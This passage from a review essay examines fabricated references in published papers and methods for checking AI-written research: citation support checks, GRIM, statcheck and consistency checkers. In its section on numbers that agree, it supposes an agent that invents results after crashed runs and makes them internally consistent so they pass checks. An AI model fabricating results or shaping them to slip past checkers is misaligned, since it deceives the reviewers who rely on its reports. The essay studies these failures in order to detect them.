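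The 85.3% figure leaves out every manuscript that a journal rejected. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) quote Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, a company that screens references for publishers, as saying that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Shockman has a product to sell, and editors may have rejected many of those submissions for unrelated reasons. Still, the two findings are compatible, because journals may reject many papers with bad references and rarely fix the references in those they accept.

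### A narrower count in biomedicine

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a second large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took about 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, looked up the identifier attached to each reference, and compared the record with the cited details. If they didn't match, the system searched four databases for the title. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them listed the title, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

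The audit has two measures of the increase, which are easy to confuse:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | about 57 |

One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000. Those 36 papers contain the 57 references, or about 1.6 each.

In a check of 500 records, the system's estimated precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references are real after all. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate recall. The team could verify only 97.1 million of the papers' 126 million references, and it excluded references without PubMed identifiers. Invented references are probably more common among those it left out, because a work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own.

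This may explain much of the gap between the two audits. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references, given about 39 verified references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 20 times as high. The *Lancet* figure is closer to a minimum because the system searched for each suspect reference individually, whereas the PubMed Central figure includes references without identifiers and possibly some matching failures. Both audits show a sharp rise from mid-2024, but the actual level is very uncertain.

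Topaz and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the fabricated references came from uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct, or paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts and authorship. In one surgical journal, the same two core authors appeared on 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references. Changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes may also have contributed to the rise.

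Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that, at the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were only months old, so some publishers may not have known about the problem yet.

### Smaller samples and what the counts leave out

*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI randomly sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly over five large publishers. Software ranked them by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and the journalists couldn't tell for the other 13. Naddaf and Quill apply the rate of 65 in 4,000, about 1.6%, to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and offer a rough estimate of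 more than 110,000 with invalid references. The rate is probably too low for the sampled publishers, since the software also flagged some risk in a few hundred papers that nobody checked.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. The company sells the detector, so it benefits from a high number, but anyone can look up the references it listed. Its sample of submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, was probably not typical. GPTZero reported confirmed fabrications in 50 of the 300 submissions it scanned, a rate that would mean more than 3,000 such papers among all 19,525 submissions. The ICLR chairs told *Nature* that only about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, even before people had weeded out the false alarms.

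All of these studies mix papers written without AI, papers written with some AI help, and papers largely generated by a model, so none of their rates is an error rate for autonomous research agents. The 0.39% for arXiv, for example, is an average that includes many papers with no AI involvement. Zhao and colleagues infer AI use from the wording of abstracts, which can't show whether a model only polished the prose or also supplied the bibliography.

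### Screening at conferences

ICLR 2026 treated a hallucinated reference as a breach of its code of ethics and rejected papers for it without review (desk rejection). GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. ICLR (2026) calls the false-positive rate significant. For example, GPTZero flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, checked the flags first, and the program chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

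Checking 9,000 flags once, at five minutes each, would take 750 hours. The chairs haven't disclosed how many papers they rejected for hallucinated references. The conference's 779 desk rejections were for violations of all kinds.

ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, also issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers in 2026. Its executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

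### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks both count as such evidence. Dietterich's reason, quoted by 404 Media, is that "we can't trust anything in the paper" after such a lapse. One offence is enough for a ban, but The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the penalty and that authors can appeal.

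arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to CERN Courier (2026) in July. The ban enforces an existing policy on content. Suspended authors can ask to return after the year, but arXiv may then accept only work that has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Co-authors normally share responsibility, though not if someone added their names without consent. Software finds some of the offending papers and readers report others. Sigurðsson says that the main difficulty is the work of testing detection tools and putting them into service, because they go out of date quickly as AI improves and users adapt.

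Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Each case takes time from moderators who are already overloaded, and submissions have doubled in two years (Gault, 2026). Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which cites *Nature*. The limit doesn't address references directly, but it could give moderators more time for each paper. It hasn't done so yet. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the total is still growing.

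### Correcting or retracting published papers

Publishers follow different rules for manuscripts they haven't yet accepted. Springer Nature withdraws any submission in which it finds hallucinated references, whereas Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

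There is more disagreement about published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of JAMA journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains a hallucinated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two such references are incidental to the findings (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The choice matters because 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two.

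In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini distinguish invented references by what they are used for. The cited works in a literature review are its data, so inventing one can amount to fabricating data, while an invented reference in an introduction may not affect the results. This is a sensible way to decide between correction and retraction, but an editor has to read the paper to apply it. It also makes review articles the most pressing cases, and their fabrication rate in the *Lancet* audit was 57% higher than that of other papers.

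Authors can introduce such errors even when they start from real sources. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted on July 6, 2026. Its two authors had a list of PubMed numbers, each identifying one article, and used Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the output, and most of the dozen or so references in the published article could not be traced. They had also used AI to generate a figure, against the journal's rules. An ordinary program could have used the same numbers to fetch the correct details from PubMed.

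## Checking that a source supports the sentence that cites it

A support check compares the citing sentence with the content of the source. Even if reference 12 in the test sentence matches a library record in every field, the 0.061 might not appear in the cited paper, or it might appear there as the result of something else. Because a person or a language model has to read the source, the check is slower than an existence check and its verdicts are more open to argument.

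People misquote their sources too. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) estimates that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) gives a rate of 14.5%, from a 2017 review of 15 studies. A few unsupported citations in an agent's paper therefore don't show that the agent did worse than a human author would have.

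### Four steps, applied to the 0.061

To continue the constructed example, suppose that reference 12 proposes a new encoder and compares it with an older one:

| Encoder tested in reference 12 | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Older encoder | 0.061 |
| New encoder | 0.043 |

Its abstract gives neither number, only a reduction in error of "about 30%".

The first step is to split the sentence into separate claims, because one can be right and another wrong. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, used GPT-4 to do this for medical answers. It split a sentence that gave the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women into two statements, one for each sex. A doctor compared 330 such statements with the original answers and found that GPT-4 had added nothing and left out six. The end of the test sentence also claims two things, that reference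 12 reports a mean relative error of 0.061 and that the agent's encoder did better than the work in reference 12.

The checker then needs the full text. Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, looks for a copy on the user's computer before trying 14 open-access sources. For a typical paper with 50 references, it can download about 30. It also checks that each file is the cited paper.

To find the relevant passage, the program converts the claim and each section of the source into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It then gives a language model only the sections closest to the claim. This reduces the number of model calls per paper from about 2,000 to 800, but the model can't take into account caveats in the other sections. If the model finds no support, the program picks out the most relevant sentences and asks it again.

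Finally, the model or person decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent. Reference 12 gives a mean relative error of 0.061, but for the older encoder, so a checker that looks only for the number will wrongly pass the sentence. The new encoder's error is 0.043, lower than the agent's 0.045, so the source contradicts the claim that the agent's encoder did better. A checker with only the abstract should return "silent" for both claims.

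A claim may still be true if the cited source doesn't address it. The evidence may be in another paper, and the author may only have to change the citation.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well the citations in a text hold up. They share their names with the measures of a checker's accuracy, but here they apply to the text under test:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a citation

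citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose a paragraph makes five claims that need a source. Two claims have one supporting citation each. A third has three citations, only one of which supports it. The fourth has one citation that doesn't support it, and the fifth has no citation. Three of the five claims are supported, so recall is 60%. Three of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Deleting the other three citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%.

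Published scores depend on how each team applies these definitions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a training method for research agents, instructs its judge to accept a citation that supports "some key points" of a statement. A source that supports only half of a claim therefore receives full credit.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, use two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A 1 in grid C means that the statement cites the source, and a 1 in grid F means that the source supports the statement. Then

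citation accuracy = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣF

where ⊙ multiplies matching cells and Σ adds up a grid. In their worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Accuracy is citation precision under another name. Thoroughness is stricter than recall, because a statement with one good citation loses marks if other listed sources support it too.

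Accuracy and thoroughness can differ widely. In tests with 303 questions in August 2025, Microsoft's Copilot in its deep research mode scored 62.1% for accuracy but only 13.2% for thoroughness. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 79.1% for accuracy and 87.5% for thoroughness.

SciFact, a dataset from 2020, contains 1,409 scientific claims that experts labelled against the abstracts of research papers. In 2021 Rashkin and colleagues called a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a human reviewer would agree that it is true, given the source. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues introduced what became the standard measure of citation recall in text written by language models.

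Wu and colleagues then automated the whole procedure for medical answers with a system called SourceCheckup and tested five models on 1,200 questions. Even for GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The test was lenient because a statement passed if any source listed in the answer supported it.

### How often the sources support the text

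A broader comparison from May 2026 covers 14 models and 130 research questions. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had each model search the web and write a report with citations. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

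| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Cited facts with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For most of the models, around half of the cited facts failed the check. A reader who clicks on a few of these citations may well stop there, because the links work and lead to relevant pages.

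Some of those facts may be true. The judge gave a claim zero whether the page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it or the judge couldn't decide. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the source may have been relevant only to the last sentence. Newer models have replaced all five and may do better.

Models that searched more had a smaller share of their cited facts supported by the sources. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, 79% of its cited facts passed. The share fell to 46% with 10 calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think that a model mixes up facts when it has to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't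 separate the two effects.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied where unsupported sentences come from in three open-source systems. In each system, some agents summarise web pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each unsupported sentence, they worked backwards from the report, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received, until they reached the agent that introduced the error.

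In AI-Q, only about 31% of these errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that the agent's own input didn't support. In the rest, the agent's input contained the information, but the agent left out the citation, gave too few citations or relied on a note that had none. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator, which runs on a small model, repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. A low recall score can therefore come from missing citations or from confabulation. Someone with the agent's logs can often restore a missing citation, but an invented statistic has to be removed.

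Agents that summarised one document at a time were the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. Agents that wrote notes from several documents made mistakes in 47% to 71% of the sentences tested.

Most of these reports cite web pages on general topics. Scientific papers are longer and put more of their evidence in tables, so the rates for AI-written analyses could be quite different.

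### Ways to get a real source wrong

Overstatement is easy to miss because the source and the sentence are on the same subject. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a study in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 cardiology reviews with web search. Researchers compared the 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The article describes the threat as "real papers cited for claims they never actually made". But 77% of the errors were PubMed numbers that led to a different article from the one in the reference. Such errors don't show whether the intended article supported the claim, so citing the study for a rate of unsupported claims would overstate what it found.

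Dropping a caveat can turn a cautious finding into a false one. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the capability of the underlying model explains which errors a system makes. They call this an observation, not a controlled result, because they did not rerun AI-Q or MS-Agent with a single model in every role. A checker could easily pass a sentence that cites them as having proved the explanation, because nearly all its wording would match the source.

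Authors also cite a paper for a result that it only repeats from another source. Samsonau's paper mentions the 14.5% rate of quotation errors as background to a description of software, but the figure comes from Mogull's 2017 review, which recalculated it from earlier studies. Citing Samsonau for the measurement would send readers to a paper with no data on quotation errors.

A number can come from the wrong table, as the 0.061 did, or from the wrong test. Samsonau inserted 68 fake citation commands and broken cross-references into papers and reports that sciwrite-lint found 67 of them, a recall of 98.5%. Citing that figure as the accuracy of the program's support check would be a mistake, because the test did not measure whether the program can tell a supported claim from an unsupported one.

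A retracted paper can still support the sentence that cites it. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a short doorstep conversation could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for months. Their article fully supports a sentence saying so, but the journal retracted it the following year over problems with the data. Catching this takes a separate lookup, and sciwrite-lint checks each identifier against Retraction Watch's database of more than 60,000 entries. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source is suitable from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. A checker may also need to ask whether the study is out of date or covered the wrong population.

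### Why the check can fail

Paywalls often leave the checker with only an abstract. In tests by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, about 15% of the web addresses led to pages that were paywalled or unavailable, and the researchers left those sources out of their calculations. Samsonau points out that the model that wrote the sentence may also have had only the abstract and filled in plausible details. A checker who can't get the full text either can't verify those details.

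Even a checker with the full text may find that the source contradicts itself. DeepTRACE gives the citation accuracy of Google's Gemini as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the discussion below the table. If a sentence cites either number, one passage supports it and the other contradicts it, so the verdict depends on which passage the checker happens to retrieve.

Tables and figures cause additional problems. Hirsch and colleagues left table cells out of their evaluation, and sciwrite-lint can't read figures stored as line drawings in a PDF unless it has the source files. Software that converts a PDF to plain text can also separate numbers from their labels, so the 0.061 might appear in a string of digits with nothing to show that it belongs to the older encoder.

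Some claims need several sources. A sentence such as "three groups have now found this effect" may cite three papers, none of which supports it alone. SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE compare each statement with one source at a time, so they would fail this sentence even if the papers together support it. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by joining all the relevant passages before they test for support. When scoring citation precision, a fair rule is to credit any citation whose removal would leave the remaining sources insufficient.

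Careful readers also disagree. Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students label each of 50 sentences, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a third person settled the disagreements, the automated method matched 76% of the final labels. Wu and colleagues had an easier task, with only two possible verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, which was more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average. The DeepTRACE judge's labels had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels.

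In the constructed sentence, for example, one reader will accept "the 0.061 reported in [12]" because the number appears in reference 12, while another will reject it because the wording implies that 0.061 is reference 12's own result. Both readings are reasonable, so a difference of a few points between two systems' scores means little.

### What retrieval solves

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind retrieve papers before writing, and their makers present this as a remedy for bad citations. Tay, who works at the Singapore Management University library, describes one way to build such a tool. The program gives each retrieved paper a tag, such as R1, and the model cites papers by tag in its draft. Ordinary code then confirms that each tag belongs to a retrieved paper and fills in the reference from the stored record, so the model can't invent one. If a tag doesn't match,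 the model has to write a new draft.

Tay tested this with 100 references, half from each of the two tools. A checker matched 93 of them with high confidence, 14 of those with minor errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven, which all turned out to be real works. With no invented references in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, but the two earlier studies Tay reviews also found essentially none.

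Web search alone gives less protection. The models that wrote the cardiology reviews could all search the web, but many of their references still had the wrong PubMed number. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. The code that ties each reference to a stored record probably explains most of the difference.

The same code can't check whether the model has represented a paper accurately. A model may cite R1 for a claim that came from R2, or cite R1 correctly but exaggerate its findings. A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for open reviews of preprints, describes a medical research system whose citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9 after a team added a repair step. But the score measured only whether the new references existed, and nobody had tested whether they supported the sentences that cited them. A repair step of this kind could make matters worse by replacing an obviously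 fake reference with a real but irrelevant one, which is harder to spot.

Retrieval does help with support indirectly, because it leaves a record of what the agent read. Hirsch and colleagues judged each report against the stored pages instead of downloading them again and risking a paywall or changed text. Developers can also use retrieval to show the model more of each source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that giving a small model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58%. With the longer extracts, the share was also 58% when the researchers supplied the correct sources themselves, so for this model the amount of each source it saw mattered more than whether the source was the right one.

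Hirsch and colleagues tried a similar change in AI-Q, replacing the notes that reach the orchestrator with extracts from the original pages. Over 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no loss in report quality. The recall figures have standard errors of about four points, so part of the gain in recall may be due to chance. Even with the extracts, the sources the system cited did not support about 30% of the claims that needed a citation.

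## Testing reported numbers against each other

The test sentence gives the encoder's mean relative error as 0.045, a number from the agent's own work. Only the agent's files can show whether a run produced it. But a reader with only the paper can still test whether its numbers are consistent, because many of them are related by arithmetic. For example, a total must equal the sum of its parts, and the accuracy in the abstract must match the accuracy in the table.

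### Means that cannot occur

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies to averages of whole numbers. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives an invented example in which 28 people rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. Each rating is a whole number, so their sum must be one too. To two decimal places, a sum of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and the next possible sum, 146, gives 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings can have a mean of 5.19.

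In general, a mean M of N whole-number scores, reported to D decimal places, is possible only if there is a whole number in the interval

[(M − 0.5 × 10^−D) × N, (M + 0.5 × 10^−D) × N)

which includes its lower end but not its upper end. For the pig ratings it runs from 145.18 to 145.46. The interval is N × 10^−D wide, so with two decimal places it always contains a whole number once N reaches 100, and the test can't catch anything. Below that, a wrong mean may still pass by luck. With 75 people, a random wrong mean has a 75% chance of passing, though six wrong means have only a 17.8% chance of all passing.

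If the score is an average over several questions, N is the number of people times the number of questions. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three decimal places, so the test works on samples of up to 1,000. Brown and Heathers leave it to the reader to show that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible (246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%). The percentage version is probably the most useful for machine learning papers, because an accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test questions. The test can't check the 0.045, because a relative error doesn't have to be a multiple of anything.

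Brown and Heathers went through 260 psychology articles and found 71 they could test, of which 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. In nine cases the authors supplied the data or enough detail to check, and all nine articles had reporting errors. The causes were mundane, such as a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells or a sample size that still counted people the authors had excluded. In one of the nine, Brown and Heathers had also raised a false alarm because they mistook an average over several questions for a single rating.

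*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists other ways to misapply the test. Ages look like whole numbers, but researchers sometimes record them in fractions of a year. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible and a mean of 3.40 is not, so the verdict can depend on whether some software dropped a final zero. Rounding rules also differ. A total of 275 from 88 people gives exactly 3.125, which most people round to 3.13 but the programming language R rounds to 3.12, so Brown and Heathers accept either. (Their preprint gives this total as 297, which would make the mean 3.375. Even papers about arithmetic errors contain them.)

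### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers calculate it from a test statistic, such as t, and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Psychology papers usually print all three together, so anyone can redo the calculation. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called statcheck that does this automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

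Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p < .01. With 28 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.20 gives a p-value of about .036, so statcheck flags the result as inconsistent. It labels an inconsistency "gross" when the reported and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of .05, the usual threshold for significance, but here both are below it. Statcheck also allows for rounding, so it would accept t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives .0498.

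Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and extracted 258,105 results. About half of the articles with extracted results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. These articles date from 1985 to 2013, before language models could have written them, so an inconsistent p-value is not a sign of machine authorship.

Statcheck can also flag correct results. It assumes a two-tailed test, which counts extreme results in both directions, unless the article contains a term such as "one-tailed" and the result would be consistent as a one-tailed test. It also does not account for corrections for multiple testing, which raise p-values. A team that included one of Nuijten's co-authors had checked 49 articles by hand and found 4.3% of results inconsistent. On the same articles, statcheck flagged 7.2% of the results it read. About half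 of the difference arose because statcheck flags "p = .000", which the hand checkers had accepted, and the rest because it ignored corrections for multiple testing. Statcheck read only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted, mainly because it skips tables and results with another number between the test statistic and the p-value.

In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) ran statcheck on 187 short strings. It ignored results with a semicolon in place of a comma or square brackets in place of round ones. It also read R², a measure of how well a model fits, as the chi-square statistic and reported an error. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. That seems too strong for papers that keep to the APA format, where checking a flag takes a minute. But if statcheck reports no problems, it may have found no results it could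 read. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that extracts and checks results from tables, which fills one of the gaps in statcheck's coverage.

Few journals outside psychology use the APA format, as Nuijten and colleagues found when choosing their sample. A machine learning paper like the one in the constructed example may not report any p-values.

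### Language models that read the whole paper

A language model can look for contradictions without needing a fixed format. Samsonau's sciwrite-lint, the program that checks citations on the user's own computer, also has a small model read the whole manuscript and look for seven kinds of problem:

- numbers in the text that contradict a table
- percentages that should add up to 100% but don't
- totals that don't match their parts
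- a sample size that changes between sections without explanation
- an abstract that contradicts the body
- statistical results that contradict their description in words
- causal claims that the study's design can't support

Other checks compare sections in pairs, and four deal with figures. If an agent added two training runs late and updated only the abstract, the paper would report five seeds in the abstract and three elsewhere. This kind of drift is a danger in text that a model revises repeatedly. Samsonau cites a study by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over a chain of edits.

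Samsonau doesn't report the accuracy of any of these seven checks. Claude Sonnet judged 379 findings of all kinds from the program and called 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false ones concerned references, and Samsonau has since changed how the program matches references. These percentages therefore don't show how often a warning about, say, a sample size is right.

One weakness of this design is that the model may misread a number or get the arithmetic wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer, Skepthical, that leaves most of the arithmetic to ordinary code. Two models from different companies first read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each statement, they copy out the number and at least eight consecutive words around it, and choose one of eleven kinds of check, such as a column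 total or a ratio. A program keeps only the statements on which both models agree. A third model then receives the passage, but not the number the first two copied out, and has to report which number the passage contains. If its answer matches, fixed code does the calculation. These steps make it unlikely that the checker will confabulate the number it is checking. One of the first two models also rereads the whole paper for contradictions that the code can't find, and the program labels these findings as not mechanically verified.

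### How many errors these systems find

Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 90 numerical errors, along with other kinds of errors, into 30 recent papers. The numerical errors ranged from a small change in the second decimal place between abstract and body to percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of numerical errors that some of the systems found. Each system except Skepthical ran once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with long, detailed instructions.

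| System | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Its own | 80% | 91% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 13% | 4% |

With 45 errors in each field, differences of a few points mean little, but the effect of the instructions on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is far too large to be chance. Using the same model and tools both times, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers when given detailed instructions, but only read each paper and replied when given the single-sentence prompt.

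The systems also reviewed clean copies of the papers. A panel of language models and some mechanical checks found that 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. Those rates cover flags of every kind and don't count ambiguous ones as false, so they can't be used to calculate precision for numerical errors.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a checker built on GPT-5, in which one model looks for objective mistakes and a second tries to remove false alarms. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%. Precision might be lower on other papers, because the researchers measured it only on papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake. To measure recall, they inserted 90 errors, and the checker found 60.0% of them and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. It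 also flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers from leading machine learning venues, so finding a few mistakes in an agent's paper doesn't show that the paper is worse than a typical published one.

Recall can be much lower for other errors and other models. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on the text of papers with known errors. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%.

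### Why numbers that agree may still be invented

Zubeldia and colleagues created their numerical errors by making numbers inconsistent with each other, but confabulated numbers can still be consistent. Suppose the agent's training runs crashed and it invented the results in the test sentence. It writes a table with errors of 0.043, 0.045 and 0.047 for the three seeds, which average 0.045. It repeats the 0.045 in the abstract and, in the discussion, correctly describes it as 26% lower than 0.061. These invented results would pass all the checks described so far.

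The paper would pass again if the three errors were changed to 0.033, 0.035 and 0.037, the mean to 0.035 and the reduction to 43%. At most one version can be what the runs produced, and here neither is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about GRIM and statcheck, which test whether numbers fit together and not whether a run produced them. Passing such a test never shows that anyone measured the numbers, but failing one shows, if the test's assumptions hold, that something in the report is wrong, and sometimes that a number is impossible.

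A language model can also easily produce numbers that agree with each other. It generates each number based on the preceding text, so once a table is in place, it can copy from the table, average a column or run a line of code to get the percentages right. People writing an honest paper may report the wrong sample size or copy a number incorrectly, as happened in several of the articles that Brown and Heathers checked. A confabulated paper can therefore be more consistent than an honest one. Agents do contradict themselves, as the reviews of the FARS papers show, but an agent that runs these checks on its own draft can remove the contradictions without running any experiments.

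Invented data can fit a physical law too closely. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) examines current and voltage measurements that a language model made up. The noise looked realistic, but the data fitted Ohm's law to within about 10^−17 ohm, compared with about 10^−3 ohm for real measurements. A gap that small is typical of a computer's rounding error, so the model may have calculated one column from another. This test needs the raw data and a known physical law, and a model could defeat it by adding noise in the right place.

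In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) detect invented results using only a paper's published tables. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language processing with invented results, then showed 25 of the tables and 25 real ones to three doctoral students. The students scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical detector scored 0.987 on papers from GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers from the newer GPT-5.2. Its main clue is that invented tables tend to combine labels that a language model rates as predictable with digits that it rates as unpredictable. Invented tables also have fewer of the arithmetic relations common in real ones, such as a reported difference that equals a score minus its baseline, so the models' numbers were less coherent than they could have been.

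However, all the real tables in this benchmark came from human authors and all the invented ones from language models, so the detector may partly be recognising machine-written tables rather than invented numbers. Checking an agent's paper would require distinguishing the agent's real results from its invented ones. The benchmark can't test this because it contains no real results from agents.

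## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

To find out whether the encoder's mean relative error was 0.045, a checker has to look for the result in the agent's files. *Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026, shows how often such a check fails. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a good one would have to contain. The resulting 15 open problems are in fields from quantum computing to materials science, and an agent can work on all of them by computation alone. Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

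The agents had the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the team could restart it for up to five rounds to review its own work, though an audit of 64 runs found that these reviews were usually too lenient. Among other rules, the instructions required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

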